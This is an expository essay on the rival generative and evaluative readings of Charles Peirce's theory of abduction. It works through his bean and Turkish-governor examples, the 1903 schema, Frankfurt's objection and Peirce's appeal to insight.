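# Generative and evaluative readings of Peirce's abduction

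## What Peirce called abduction and why his readers disagree

Late in his career, Charles S. Peirce gave the name "abduction" to the inference from a surprising fact to a hypothesis that would explain it. Peirce (1839–1914) was an American logician and the founder of pragmatism, the doctrine that the meaning of an idea lies in its conceivable practical effects. He worked for thirty-two years at the U.S. Coast and Geodetic Survey, where he measured gravity with pendulums.

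Peirce wrote about abductive inference for almost fifty years, and at various times he also called it hypothesis, presumption and retroduction. His readers still disagree about what it does. Some think people use it to produce hypotheses. Others think people use it to evaluate hypotheses they already have, but disagree about whether a favorable evaluation means that a hypothesis is worth testing or that it is probably true.

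### Deduction, induction and hypothesis

Before Peirce, logicians commonly sorted arguments into deductive and inductive ones. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Charles Sanders Peirce*, he held from about 1865 that the arguments they called inductive were of two quite different kinds. His best-known illustration, from an August 1878 article in the *Popular Science Monthly*, uses a bag of beans and three statements, which he called the rule, the case and the result. Each of the three kinds of argument starts from two of the statements and concludes the third.

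| Inference | Premises | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Deduction | Rule: every bean in the bag is white. Case: this handful came from the bag. | Result: this handful is white. |
| Induction | Case: this handful came from the bag. Result: this handful is white. | Rule: every bean in the bag is white. |
| Hypothesis | Rule: every bean in the bag is white. Result: this handful is white. | Case: this handful came from the bag. |

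Only the deduction guarantees its conclusion. A single black bean at the bottom of the bag would make the induction's conclusion false. To illustrate hypothesis, Peirce imagined walking into a room with several bags of different beans and a handful of white beans on the table. He searches the bags, finds one that contains only white beans, and infers "as a probability, or as a fair guess" that the handful came from that bag, though it may have come from somewhere else.

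He added a story from his travels. He landed at a seaport in a Turkish province and met a man on horseback, with four horsemen holding a canopy over his head. The governor of the province was the only person Peirce could think of who would receive so great an honor, so he inferred that this was the governor. The inference was only as good as his candidate list (the set of hypotheses actually under consideration). That list had a single entry, though a visiting prince would also have accounted for the canopy.

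On this early account, induction takes us from observed facts to more facts of the same sort, while hypothesis takes us to something of a different sort, often something nobody could observe. In another of Peirce's examples, no one can now meet Napoleon, but we suppose he existed because that explains the documents and monuments we have.

In 1878 Peirce thought that such an inference should usually not convince us very far, and that often we only surmise that its conclusion may be true. But he also described a stronger case, in which an anonymous text is found on a torn piece of paper, and searchers find a sheet whose torn edge fits it exactly in a suspect's desk that only the suspect could open. Peirce called it a fair inference that the suspect wrote the text, because torn sheets very rarely fit by accident and so few inferences of this sort would mislead. Here he was claiming that the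 evidence makes the conclusion probably true. In the same article he gave rules for making hypotheses yield probable results. An inquirer should state the hypothesis as a question before making the observations that will test it, avoid picking only the predictions it is known to be good at, and record the failures honestly. So in 1878 Peirce used "hypothesis" to cover making a guess, testing it and judging the result.

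### From a weak syllogism to the first stage of inquiry

Most later scholars start from the account of Peirce's development that Burks gave in *Peirce's Theory of Abduction* (1946). In his early period, Peirce treated abduction as an "evidencing process", a weak form of argument in which data support the hypothesis that explains them. Later he widened the idea of inference to include methods of inquiry, and abduction came to include the method of discovering hypotheses. The change was gradual, and Burks dated its beginning to 1891, when Peirce left his government post. K. T. Fann put the division at 1890 in a 1970 study, which Mohammadian follows in *Abduction*.

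Peirce looked back on his early theory several times and did not always describe it the same way. In 1902 he confessed to a "capital error" in his 1883 essay on probable inference. He had failed to see that the reasoning he was analyzing there could not be the reasoning that leads us to adopt a hypothesis. He blamed his absorption in "syllogistic forms", which he had made "more fundamental than they really are". He added that as long as he thought that way, his idea of abduction confused two kinds of reasoning.

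A year later, in the manuscript of a Lowell lecture, *MS 475-476* (1903), he criticized himself less. He wrote that his papers of 1867, 1869 and 1878 had correctly described the difference between the three inferences, and that he only later became "so preoccupied with Induction" that he mistook abduction for a variety of it. He added that even the 1883 essay had openly confined itself to the verification of theories and left aside another branch of logic, which studies how scientific conceptions arise. By 1910 he was again admitting to a broader mistake, saying that he had "more or less mixed up hypothesis and induction" in almost everything he had printed before the turn of the century. These accounts are not quite consistent, and whether the examples of the beans and the governor count as abduction in Peirce's mature sense depends partly on which account one believes.

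In outline, Peirce's mature theory divides inquiry into three stages. In abduction, inquirers put forward a hypothesis that would make a surprising fact unsurprising. In deduction, they work out what else they should observe if the hypothesis is true. In induction, which now means all experimental testing, they find out whether they do observe it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, if the predictions hold, inquirers deduce further ones and test again, and if the predictions fail, they return to abduction for a new hypothesis that must also explain the failure.

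Peirce's mature theory requires more work in the Turkish port example than he did in 1878. The canopy suggests that the rider is the governor. If he is, people in the street should know him by that title, so one asks them. How firmly to believe the hypothesis depends on their answers, not on the canopy.

According to Burks, Peirce's early distinction between induction and abduction survived in modified form as a distinction between quantitative and qualitative induction. Much of what Peirce had once called hypothesis, including the kind of evidential argument that the torn paper illustrates, thus moved to the testing stage. So a reader in this dispute who quotes the early papers to show that abduction supports belief may be quoting a description of what Peirce later called induction.

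Paavola (2005), in *Peircean abduction*, finds a sharper break in Peirce's attitude to instinct. In 1883 Peirce rejected the proposal that hypothetical inference owes its validity to some special fit between the human mind and the universe. If it did, he argued, the inference would not be valid in itself but would be a probable deduction from an unstated premise about that fit. Twenty years later he made such a fit central to abduction. He called it insight, an instinct for guessing, and thought that without it nobody would hit on a true hypothesis in any reasonable time. The later Peirce therefore faced the question of where hypotheses come from, which had not come up in his syllogisms of 1878.

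### Five steps and the readings of them

Inquiry goes from a surprise to a settled belief in five steps: noticing the surprising fact, forming hypotheses about it, choosing one to test, testing it, and accepting it. Peirce counted the stages differently, but this finer division makes it easier to see what his readers disagree about.

Peirce's readers agree on how abduction starts. In *Guessing*, an essay from about 1907, Peirce wrote that we collect observations and half-conscious expectations until an experience contradicts them. We then turn over what we remember and try to arrange it so that the experience "shall no longer appear surprising". This rearrangement is what he meant by explaining, and it consists in supposing that the odd facts belong to a larger system that we have only partly seen.

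After that, the readings diverge. The standard classification comes from a 2008 article by Daniel McKaughan. Mohammadian adopts and extends it in *Beyond the Instinct-Inference Dichotomy*.

| Step | At the Turkish port | Who calls this step abduction |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing a surprising fact | A man rides by under a canopy | Nobody; it supplies the starting point |
| Forming hypotheses | The governor comes to mind, then perhaps a visiting prince | Generative and two-phase readings |
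| Choosing one to test | Try "governor" first, since any passer-by can answer | Pursuit and two-phase readings |
| Testing | Ask the passers-by | Nobody; Peirce assigned this to deduction and induction |
| Accepting | Conclude that the rider is the governor | Justificatory reading |

On the generative reading, abduction is forming new explanatory hypotheses. N. R. Hanson read Peirce this way in 1958, when he presented Kepler's discovery of the planets' elliptical orbits as a case of abduction. Jaakko Hintikka and Daniel Campos later read Peirce the same way.

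On the evaluative reading, abduction is a way of judging hypotheses that are already available. This reading has two versions. McKaughan defends the pursuit reading, on which abduction determines which available hypothesis is worth testing next. Mohammadian lists Larry Laudan, Peter Achinstein and Tomis Kapitan on the same side. He also lists Harry Frankfurt, but this is less certain because, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Peirce on Abduction*, Frankfurt thought several passages in Peirce suggested this reading but then rejected it.

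On the justificatory reading, abduction gives grounds for believing that a hypothesis is true or probable. The table places this reading at acceptance, although a defender could say that a good explanation earns some credence before any test. McKaughan and Mohammadian both reject this reading of Peirce. It persists largely because many philosophers equate abduction with inference to the best explanation. Gilbert Harman gave that name in 1965 to inferring that a hypothesis is true because it explains the evidence better than any rival.

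Mohammadian's own view is the two-phase reading, which he calls the Unified Interpretation. In this reading, abduction first forms a few hypotheses and then ranks them for testing. Despite its name, what Paavola calls the "evaluative" sense of abduction also includes forming hypotheses, so it comes closest to the two-phase reading.

The dispute matters to anyone who must guess a trained AI system's goal, because advice on ranking or accepting guesses is of little use when nobody has thought of the right one.

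### The passages behind the dispute

Scholars cite Peirce by the volume and paragraph of the *Collected Papers*, which began to appear in the 1930s. This numbering often makes the text look more orderly than it is, because the editors assembled many entries from manuscript passages written in different periods, some of which contradict one another. Secondary sources also give conflicting volume and paragraph numbers.

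The generative reading rests mainly on a 1903 passage, paragraph 5.171 of the *Collected Papers*, where Peirce defines abduction as "the process of forming an explanatory hypothesis" and calls it the only logical operation that introduces a new idea. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy supplement cites it as 5.172, but Mohammadian and Burks, who was an editor of the *Collected Papers*, cite it as 5.171.

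Eighteen paragraphs later, at 5.189, Peirce changes the verb to "adopting". In the section printed as *§2. Abduction and Perceptual Judgments*, he refers to "the operation of adopting an explanatory hypothesis" and adds that this "is just what abduction is". The often-quoted three-line schema follows directly, and its conclusion is that there is reason to suspect that the hypothesis is true.

The third passage, at 7.219, comes from a manuscript of 1901, two years earlier. Peirce asks there what principles should guide abduction, which he describes as "the process of choosing a hypothesis". Other texts from the time fit this description well. At 6.525, also from 1901, he writes of preferring one hypothesis over others that would explain the fact equally well, and in 1902 he says we have to select the one "suitable for being tested by experiment".

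Forming, adopting and choosing are three different acts. Peirce's long development does not explain why he describes abduction in all three ways, since the first two passages come from the same course of Harvard lectures on pragmatism and all three belong to his late period. The verbs also do not support the rival readings as clearly as their defenders would like. "Adopt" is the least precise. In 1878 Peirce described hypothesis as finding a curious circumstance, seeing what would explain it, and adopting that supposition, where "adopting" means something close to believing. In his late work it seems to mean accepting provisionally for the purpose of testing. "Choosing" is no stronger as evidence for the pursuit reading, since Paavola cites the same paragraph, 7.219, for Peirce's view that abduction comes close to guessing.

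Another passage from the Harvard lectures gives some support to the evaluative reading. In *§3. Pragmatism*, Peirce asks what good abduction is, and he answers by asking what would make a hypothesis worthy of the name. It must explain the facts and be testable by experiment. Both are standards for judging a hypothesis, whatever its origin. However, they determine only whether a hypothesis is admissible, not which of several admissible hypotheses to test first.

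The justificatory reading has the least support in the late texts. Peirce wrote in 1903 that abduction "commits us to nothing" and merely places a hypothesis on the "docket of cases to be tried". A defender of the reading can still point to 5.192, where he allows that the conclusion of an abduction is "not necessarily at the weakest grade of surmise" and describes flat assertions as conjectures of an especially hopeful grade. This implies that conjectures differ in strength even before testing, but not that we are justified in believing them.

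### Discovery and justification

A distinction that became standard only after Peirce's death has shaped how philosophers read these passages. Hans Reichenbach, a German philosopher of science, separated the context of discovery, in which someone comes upon a theory, from the context of justification, in which people assess it against the evidence. Whether Peirce got the idea of the governor from a guidebook or a dream is a matter of discovery, while checking it against the townspeople's answers is a matter of justification. According to Mohammadian, the distinction led philosophers of science to drop discovery from their subject. Many attributed discovery to genius or luck, which psychologists might study but logicians could not.

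Peirce called abduction an inference and also said that it introduces new ideas. Philosophers trained on Reichenbach's distinction assign inference to the context of justification and the introduction of new ideas to the context of discovery. One response is to treat Peirce's use of "inference" as imprecise. R. B. Braithwaite, who reviewed the *Collected Papers* in 1934, thought that Peirce departed from the orthodox account of science only by classing the thinking-up of a hypothesis as reasoning, and that this difference was merely verbal. Another response is to keep the word "inference" and place abduction in the context of justification. Most philosophers now do this, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy supplement identifies it as a main difference between current usage and Peirce's.

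Reichenbach's distinction is less useful for separating the generative reading from the pursuit reading. Choosing what to test comes after inventing a hypothesis and before accepting or rejecting it, and the choice depends on reasons, such as the cost of an experiment, that are not evidence for the hypothesis. The same supplement suggests that this choice could still count as part of discovery. If so, both readings place abduction in the context of discovery, and we cannot use Reichenbach's terms to decide between them.

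One can ask what justifies belief in a particular hypothesis, or what justifies the practice of making hypotheses at all. Bellucci and Pietarinen take up the second question in *Peirce on the Justification of Abduction*. On their reconstruction, Peirce's early answer was that abduction is itself justified by an abduction, a fundamental conjecture that underlies every particular one. He later added that this fundamental conjecture, like any other, must be tested inductively. In 1901 he described the primary hypothesis underlying all abduction as the claim that the human mind is "akin to the truth", so that a finite number of guesses will reach the right answer. He thought experience supported this hypothesis remarkably well, because he believed random guessing could never have produced the progress of science.

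## The 1903 schema and the objection that it invents nothing

Readers usually take their definition of abduction from three lines in Peirce's 1903 Harvard lectures. The governor story fits these lines easily, though Peirce told it twenty-five years earlier.

| The 1903 schema | At the Turkish port |
|---|---|
| "The surprising fact, C, is observed" | A man rides by while four horsemen hold a canopy over his head. |
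| "But if A were true, C would be a matter of course" | If the rider were the governor of the province, one would expect the canopy. |
| "Hence, there is reason to suspect that A is true" | So there is reason to suspect that the rider is the governor. |

### What each line assumes

A fact is surprising only to someone who expected something else. In a 1903 manuscript transcribed on FromThePage, Peirce wrote that a surprise makes us feel the need for an idea that will "bind the surprising phenomenon" to our earlier experience. A resident of the port who saw such processions every week would have had nothing to explain. The schema's opening line also assumes that the observer has already picked out what is odd. Peirce saw the canopy as a great honor, not as protection from the sun, and that description already brought him close to the conclusion that the man under it was the governor.

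The middle line is a conditional, and believing it takes background knowledge. Peirce had to suppose that people in a Turkish province honor their governor in this way. He did not have to suppose that they honor nobody else this way, and a visiting prince would satisfy the line equally well. He also did not need a view about how likely a governor was to be out riding that day. The phrase "a matter of course" does not specify how closely A and C must be connected. It could mean that C would follow necessarily from A, that C would be very probable, or only that C would no longer be surprising.

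As a deduction, the schema would commit the fallacy of affirming the consequent, since "if A, then C" and "C" do not together yield "A", but Peirce did not offer it as a deduction. In *Abduction and Perceptual Judgments* he wrote that abduction asserts its conclusion "only problematically or conjecturally", and he distinguished an argument's validity from its strength. On his account, an argument is valid if it has the sort of strength that is claimed for it, and a weak argument is still logical as long as it "does not pretend to a strength that it does not possess". The schema concludes only that there is reason to suspect A, which is about as much as a canopy can support.

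Peirce later tried other wordings for the conclusion. In an unsent 1905 draft to his English correspondent Victoria Welby, which Bellucci and Pietarinen quote, he wrote "It is to be inquired whether A is not true" and suggested calling the whole inference "Reasoning from Surprise to Inquiry". He meant that it would be wise to go to some expense to find out whether A is true, with the expense depending on what one would gain by knowing.

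Repeating the inference does not make its conclusion much firmer, and the conclusion is never secure until someone tests it. Suppose Peirce had also noticed people bowing as the rider passed. Both the governor hypothesis and the prince hypothesis would account for the bowing. In a 1908 manuscript, also on FromThePage, he warned that more reasoning of the same kind leaves such a conclusion "but little more Plausible than it was".

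### Frankfurt's objection, and Peirce's own version of it

In 1958 Harry Frankfurt asked what could be logical about inventing a hypothesis. Peirce's answer was that the schema gives abduction a definite logical form. Frankfurt objected that an inference of this form yields no new idea. The hypothesis A already appears in the second premise, and nobody can assert that premise without having thought of A. So A, in the words Mohammadian quotes from him, "must have been invented before the conclusion was drawn". By the time Peirce concludes that there is reason to suspect the rider is the governor, he has already thought of the governor. If abduction is the inference in the schema, then hypotheses come from somewhere else.

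The objection fits Peirce's older form of the inference less well. Paavola compares the two forms and matches the conditional in the schema with what Peirce called the rule in 1878. In the older form, the argument at the port would be: the governor rides under a canopy; this man rides under a canopy; so this man is the governor. The conclusion takes its subject from one premise and its predicate from the other, so neither premise contains all of it, and the inference does combine something. But it does not help in finding the rule, because Peirce had to think of governors before he could state it.

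Peirce himself pointed out the feature of the schema that Frankfurt objected to. In the sentence right after the schema, Peirce told his audience that A cannot be inferred abductively, or even conjectured abductively, "until its entire content is already present in the premiss". He wanted them to notice this because his argument depended on it.

That argument was about perception, and Peirce used it to defend the first of his three cotary propositions, the old maxim that nothing is in the intellect that was not first in the senses. (He meant the three to sharpen pragmatism, and "cotary" comes from the Latin for whetstone.) He also held that abduction shades into perceptual judgment without a sharp line. The only test for telling them apart is whether we can conceive of denying the judgment, and Peirce agreed with John Stuart Mill that this test is untrustworthy, since what is inconceivable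 today may seem probable tomorrow. So we can never be sure that a judgment we take for a perception is not really an abduction. This would threaten the maxim if abduction could introduce conceptual elements of its own, because some of what we attribute to the senses might then have come from our guesses. Peirce therefore asked whether the result of an abduction "can contain elements foreign to its premisses", and he used the schema to argue that it cannot.

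In the next paragraph he described the position he was defending as the claim that "quite new conceptions cannot be obtained from abduction". This is startling, because earlier in the same lectures he had said that abduction is the only logical operation that introduces a new idea. The two statements are compatible if a new idea can be a new arrangement of old conceptions. Peirce already had the conceptions of a governor, a rider and an honor, and his new idea at the port was that this rider was the governor.

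Peirce raised three objections to his own argument, and his replies partly support this reading. One objection was that new conceptions might arise in defiance of logic, whatever form abduction ought to have. He answered that any element of a conclusion that was absent from previous knowledge was not inferred, and that its first appearance in consciousness counts as a perceptual judgment. Another objection was that the argument proves too much, because it implies that every hypothesis, however fantastic, must once have appeared whole in experience. He replied that we can join separate perceptual judgments and then transform the result, so only the parts of a fantastic hypothesis need to be familiar.

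The objection Peirce called "the really serious one" concerns the middle line. Granted that the conclusion rests on a conditional, why should the "if" part of every conditional come from perception? Peirce answered that the material of any conclusion must be present "piecemeal" in its premises, and that its ultimate source is "the uncontrolled part of the mind", since any chain of controlled acts has to start somewhere. He still had to account for logical notions such as necessity and probability, which no single observation seems to contain. He argued that these cannot first appear when we adopt an inference, because adopting is an exercise of self-control, which only inhibits and "originates nothing". They must therefore appear earlier, when we first perceive that one might reason in this way.

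Peirce was discussing the notion of probability here, not governors, but his reason is general. If self-control originates nothing, then the controlled act of adopting a hypothesis does not originate the hypothesis. A few paragraphs earlier, he had used "abduction" to mean adopting an explanatory hypothesis. Anyone who wants to find the generative reading in this part of the lectures therefore has to count as abduction something that happens before the schema's middle line is in place.

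### Two defenses of different strength

In 1986 and 1987, Douglas Anderson tried to answer Frankfurt without giving up the schema. The same A appears in the middle line and the conclusion, so on his view the reasoner arrives at both lines at once. The premise comes before the conclusion logically but not in time. When the idea of a governor occurs to Peirce, he sees at the same moment that a governor would explain the canopy and that the rider may be one.

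This is a fair description of how many guesses feel, and it does show that Frankfurt's "must" is too strong. Mohammadian thinks it is not enough, because although Anderson has shown that A need not come first, A still can, and in that case it is not a result of the abduction. Suppose a fellow passenger had said on the boat, "You may see the governor today." Peirce could then have gone through the same three lines on shore with a hypothesis he had not formed. Mohammadian finds even this possibility inconsistent with Peirce's claim that only abduction generates new ideas. That seems a little hasty, since the passenger's remark might itself rest on someone's earlier abduction. A simpler difficulty is that if the premise and conclusion occur to someone together, whatever produced one also produced the other, and the schema does not describe what that was.

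Michael Hoffmann's main point in 1999 was that the schema contains no step that leads from not having A to having it. The schema relates A to the surprising fact and gives A a tentative standing. This objection does not depend on timing. Mohammadian uses Newton as an example. The fact that universal gravitation would explain the fall of an apple does not explain how Newton came to think of universal gravitation.

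The generative reading claims that abduction is the source of A, so on that reading the schema leaves out what it was supposed to describe. One might answer that no form of argument shows where its premises come from. *Modus ponens*, the rule that takes us from "if P, then Q" and "P" to "Q", does not show where P comes from, for example. But nobody has claimed that *modus ponens* is the source of its own premises.

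As Paavola reports his view, Hoffmann still considered abduction partly creative, with a perceptive element and an inferential one. The creative step is getting the hypothesis into the schema's middle line, which happens in perceiving the facts, before the inference begins. This is close to what Peirce said about first perceiving that one might reason in a certain way. The disagreement is therefore partly about labels, because a generative reader and a pursuit reader could both accept Hoffmann's account of the port and differ only over whether "abduction" covers the moment when the governor comes to mind.

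### How much weight the schema can bear

Mohammadian proposes a more radical solution. He holds that the schema is "at best marginal" in Peirce's mature theory, and that interpreters should build on insight and the economy of research instead. He is happy to keep the schema if it is compatible with those two ideas, but otherwise "the logical form must go". He applies this to objections against both readings. Frankfurt and Hoffmann have shown that the schema cannot account for how hypotheses are formed, but he thinks this is a limitation of the schema, not of abduction.

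Mohammadian points out that in 1902 Peirce admitted he had made syllogistic forms more fundamental than they are. After that, according to Mohammadian, Peirce stopped trying to formalize abduction, except in the 1903 schema, which he never mentioned again. In a 1910 letter to Paul Carus, Peirce also complained that logicians had failed to recognize abduction as inference because they had "so narrow and formalistic a conception" of inference. Mohammadian argues that Peirce would not have blamed them for this if he still believed that abduction had a logical form.

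The confession of 1902 is weak evidence, because Peirce made it a year before he wrote the schema and was criticizing his older syllogisms. *MS 475-476 (1903)*, from the Lowell lectures that he gave after the Harvard ones, is weak evidence too. He told the Lowell audience that he had dropped the syllogistic way of looking at abduction from his introductory presentation and was mentioning it only to show how the idea had first occurred to him. The schema has no syllogistic figure, so he could keep it after abandoning the figures.

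The letter to Carus is more interesting, but it does not quite support the use Mohammadian makes of it. Peirce explained in a parenthesis that he found it too formalistic to demand that an inference have "formulated judgments for its premises". People often cannot say definitely what perplexes them, but he thought they could still reason from the perplexity. Later in the letter he described someone who contemplates a surprising state of things and finally hits on a hypothesis, held as a mere possibility, that would make that state certain or fairly likely. He still called this a retroduction (an abduction). Peirce kept the surprise, the conditional link and the tentative conclusion, but gave up the requirement that the reasoner state each of them as a sentence.

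Peirce's 1911 letter to J. H. Kehler supports Mohammadian more strongly. In it, Peirce said he did not at present feel "quite convinced that any logical form can be assigned" to cover all retroductions, because by a retroduction he meant simply a conjecture that arises in the mind.

On the other side, Bellucci and Pietarinen write that the problem of the logical form of abduction "was central to Peirce". They say this in passing, to contrast it with classifying abductions into types, which interested him much less. But the 1905 draft to Welby that they quote counts against the claim that he never returned to the schema, because in it he was still revising the wording of the conclusion about A.

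These positions conflict less than they seem to, because a logician can care about a problem for decades without being satisfied with any of his solutions. Peirce expressed doubt about this one in the paragraph that follows the schema. He wrote, "Whether this be a correct account of the matter or not", and added that the mere possibility of such an account was enough for his purpose, since he needed only an example of how abduction might work without adding new conceptions. Interpreters who treat the three lines as his definition of abduction give them a larger role than he did.

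So Frankfurt's objection shows that the best-known formula for abduction is no evidence for the generative reading, but it does not refute that reading. Giving the schema less weight does not affect the rest of that lecture, and a generative reader still has to account for its claim that self-control originates nothing.

### Too many hypotheses pass

If the schema does not produce hypotheses, perhaps it filters those already thought of, selecting which to test. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy supplement on Peirce, Frankfurt rejected this proposal because infinitely many hypotheses may account for a given fact, and a filter that lets infinitely many through is of little use.

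If accounting for a fact means only entailing it, endlessly many hypotheses account for any surprising fact. For any surprising fact C and any statement Z, the hypothesis "C and Z" entails C. "The man is riding under a canopy, and the moon is full" entails that the man is riding under a canopy, and any other statement could replace the one about the moon. In the same Harvard lectures, Peirce spoke of "trillions of trillions" of possible hypotheses, and he relied on insight rather than the schema to keep the list short.

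Igor Douven, who wrote the encyclopedia supplement, doubts that Frankfurt's objection is valid. Hardly any philosopher of science now thinks that entailing a fact is enough to explain it. "A matter of course" could reasonably mean that the hypothesis gives a satisfactory explanation of the fact, and perhaps only a handful of the infinitely many hypotheses that entail C would do that. Douven leaves Peirce scholars to decide whether this reading fits the rest of Peirce's writings.

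Peirce's texts contain evidence for and against Douven's reading. In a 1901 piece on Hume, quoted by Bellucci and Pietarinen, Peirce said that a supposed state of things would explain a phenomenon that "would be a necessary consequence" of it. In another text of that year, quoted by Mohammadian, he relaxed this to consequences that are necessary or at least "very probable under the circumstances". Both definitions require only a sufficiently strong link from hypothesis to fact, and "C and Z" has the strongest possible link. But in 1903 he also said that an explanation has to connect the surprise with our earlier experience, and the full moon does not connect a canopy with anything in that experience. On balance, Douven's reading is a sensible repair that Peirce might well have accepted, though he did not write it into his definitions.

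Even with this repair, the schema admits hypotheses that nobody should spend time on. Mohammadian credits the objection to Peter Achinstein (1970) and Thomas Nickles (1980), and illustrates it with the hypothesis that he will receive a million dollars if he writes his paper. This would be a satisfactory explanation in Douven's sense, since people do write things for money and a million dollars would leave nothing puzzling about the effort. The problem is that we have no reason to think anyone made such an offer. The schema has no premise about what we already know of A apart from its connection with C, so a stricter reading of "a matter of course" cannot exclude the hypothesis.

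The same thing happens at the port. Perhaps the rider has won a bet, and the prize was to be carried through town like a pasha. If so, the canopy would be a matter of course, and hence there is reason to suspect that he has won a bet. This conclusion is worded exactly like the one about the governor. Applying the schema to the governor, the prince and the winner of the bet produces three suspicions but doesn't rank them.

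Ordering hypotheses requires comparing them, but each application of the schema deals with only one. It also requires some notion of the resources a test would take, which Peirce discussed at length elsewhere but left out of these three lines. Tomis Kapitan tried to add the missing considerations as further premises but, by his own account, did not succeed. Douven's repair would at most reduce the infinite list to a short, unordered one, and Douven remarks that Peirce's writings on abduction never mention a best explanation. The pursuit reading thus has the same trouble with the schema as the generative reading, and its defenders have to find the ranking of hypotheses in other texts.

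### A condition for admission

Peirce introduced his three-line schema with a more modest claim than either reading makes for it. In *Abduction and Perceptual Judgments*, he said that logicians had recognized long before him that a hypothesis "cannot be admitted, even as a hypothesis", unless one supposes that it would account for the facts "or some of them". Then he wrote, "The form of inference, therefore, is this", and gave the schema. The word "therefore" shows that he derived the schema from a condition that a hypothesis must meet before anyone considers it further.

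The condition is easy to meet, since the inquirer only has to suppose that the hypothesis would account for some of the facts. But it does rule out some hypotheses. The hypothesis that the rider is left-handed is easy to test, but if it were true, the canopy would be as surprising as before. The inquirer also has to explain how the hypothesis would account for the facts. Someone who suspects that the rider is a rich merchant has to say why a merchant would have a canopy, and may find that the only answer is a further guess about the customs of the province.

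A hypothesis that fails the condition may still be true. The rider may well be left-handed, for example, but the canopy is no reason to suspect it.

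## How hypotheses are formed on the generative reading

A condition for admitting hypotheses is useful only to someone who already has one. On the generative reading, abduction is how people form hypotheses. In the port example, Peirce performs the abduction when the idea of the governor occurs to him, and anything he does with it afterwards belongs to another part of inquiry.

### The textual case

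Mohammadian adds Gerhard Minnameier to Hanson, Hintikka and Campos as a defender of this reading. Hanson separated reasons for suggesting a hypothesis from reasons for accepting it, and Hintikka treated Peirce's abduction as the model for all reasoning that goes beyond its premises. Yu and Zenker (2017) give the strictest version in *Peirce Knew Why Abduction Isn't IBE*, where they argue that only generating hypotheses, not evaluating them, is abductive in Peirce's sense.

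The best passage for the generative reading is 5.171, where Peirce defines abduction as forming an explanatory hypothesis. Other passages support it. In a footnote to the 1901 manuscript on choosing hypotheses, he wrote that abduction "originates every proposition". He called it "originary" in 1902, wrote in 1903 that it "starts a new idea", and in 1908 equated it with "the spontaneous conjectures of instinctive reason". For at least seven years, then, he described abduction as a source of ideas, in texts written for different purposes.

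The remark about originating every proposition is the hardest for a pursuit reader to explain, because ranking a list of hypotheses doesn't add any new ones. Yu and Zenker also use a passage that is weaker evidence for the generative reading. Peirce wrote that an induction starts from a hypothesis "resulting from a previous Abduction", which could mean either that someone has thought of the hypothesis or that someone has picked it for testing.

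Yu and Zenker go too far when they conclude that Peirce did not make selection an aspect of abduction. The 1901 passage about choosing a hypothesis, at 7.219, counts against this conclusion. Their own argument scheme also fits their thesis badly. It adds critical questions to the 1903 schema, including whether the hypothesis is testable and plausible, so it has a step for evaluating a hypothesis but none for generating one. The texts show that Peirce often used "abduction" to mean forming hypotheses, but not that he never meant anything else.

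### Trillions of trillions of hypotheses

Peirce took the forming of hypotheses so seriously mainly because of an argument from numbers (5.172). He imagined a physicist who comes across a new phenomenon in the laboratory. It might have something to do with the conjunctions of the planets, or with the dowager empress of China having pronounced a word of mystical power at the same time a year earlier. There are "trillions of trillions" of such hypotheses, and only one is true. Since the physicist nevertheless comes close to the right one after two or three guesses, or "at the very most a dozen", Peirce concluded that physicists do not guess at random.

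Peirce's figures are definite enough to measure the narrowing, though he did not do so himself. One bit of selection halves a list of equally good candidates, so reducing a trillion trillion (10^24) candidates to one takes log₂(10^24), or about 80 bits.

| Narrowing | Calculation | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| From 10^24 possible hypotheses to a dozen | log₂(10^24 / 12) | about 76 |
| From a dozen to one | log₂(12) | about 3.6 |

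About 95 percent of the narrowing, measured in bits, has thus happened before anyone can start ranking the dozen. Peirce's figure was rhetorical, but the result does not depend much on it. If only a million hypotheses were possible, getting down to a dozen would still take about 16 of the 20 bits needed to single out one.

Bits measure how much a list has shrunk, not how much work it took to shrink it. Nobody crosses out hypotheses about the empress one at a time, and the physicist may think of the dozen in a morning and then spend ten years of experiments on the last 3.6 bits. The number of possible hypotheses is also not well defined, since anyone can lengthen the list by adding "and the moon is full" to each entry. The calculation does show that a theory of ranking leaves out most of the selecting. That is a good reason to want a theory of how people form hypotheses, but it isn't evidence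 that Peirce reserved the word "abduction" for forming hypotheses.

### Insight and its limits

Peirce attributed the narrowing to insight. Mohammadian gives insight two functions. It is inventive, because people use it to come up with hypotheses, and restrictive, because those hypotheses are mostly reasonable. Peirce's example of a newly hatched chicken shows both functions in their simplest form. The chicken can think of pecking, Peirce wrote, but "has no faculty of thinking anything else", so it does not have to search through all possible theories to arrive at the idea of picking something up and eating it.

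Human insight is looser and goes wrong more often. Peirce thought it produces more wrong guesses than right ones, but that the right ones are not hopelessly outnumbered. This agrees with what he wrote about the physicist. Someone who succeeds within a dozen guesses is right at least once in twelve, or about 8 percent of the time, while a random guess would be right once in 10^24.

Peirce argues from evolution that we should expect such a faculty. Our ancestors needed sound judgments about their surroundings and each other to hunt, farm and reproduce. In Mohammadian's reconstruction, people who had to test every hypothesis about hunting would eventually have tested whether they could kill mammoths with their bare hands. People who tended to prefer true hypotheses had fewer to test, and more of them survived. A good guess about how a thrown spear will fly also depends, at least implicitly,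 on the laws of motion. So Peirce thought that a mind formed under the influence of nature's laws should tend to guess those laws "aright, or nearly aright".

Paavola, following Timothy Shanahan, finds two further grounds for insight in Peirce. The first is metaphysical. Peirce held that mind and matter are continuous, and he wrote that nature "fecundates the mind of man with ideas" that will grow up to resemble her. The second is theistic. In 1911 he described the hints we get in abduction as coming straight from "our dear and adorable Creator". Neither ground gives any reason to think that insight stops working at some point, whereas the evolutionary argument does, as Peirce recognized.

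In his 1883 essay on probable inference, Peirce wrote that survival required only two kinds of good guesses. People needed crude notions of "force, matter, space, and time", and some idea of what other people are like and how they will act. He inferred that all human knowledge so far was, in a wide sense, either mechanical or anthropological, and presumed it always would be.

In an 1898 lecture, Peirce added that as we move further from "the surface of nature", instinct "ceases to give any decided answers", and that we would have no reason to trust any it did give. Our ancestors' lives depended on knowing how stones and animals behave, but not on knowing anything about atoms. Physicists of the time pictured molecules as very small ordinary bodies. James Clerk Maxwell, for example, had compared colliding gas molecules to billiard balls. Peirce thought physicists had already learned nearly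 everything they could from this method. Mohammadian takes him to be asking for a new method rather than announcing the end of science. This seems right, since Peirce said in the same lecture that he was looking for a plan for further advances.

### Does past success show an instinct?

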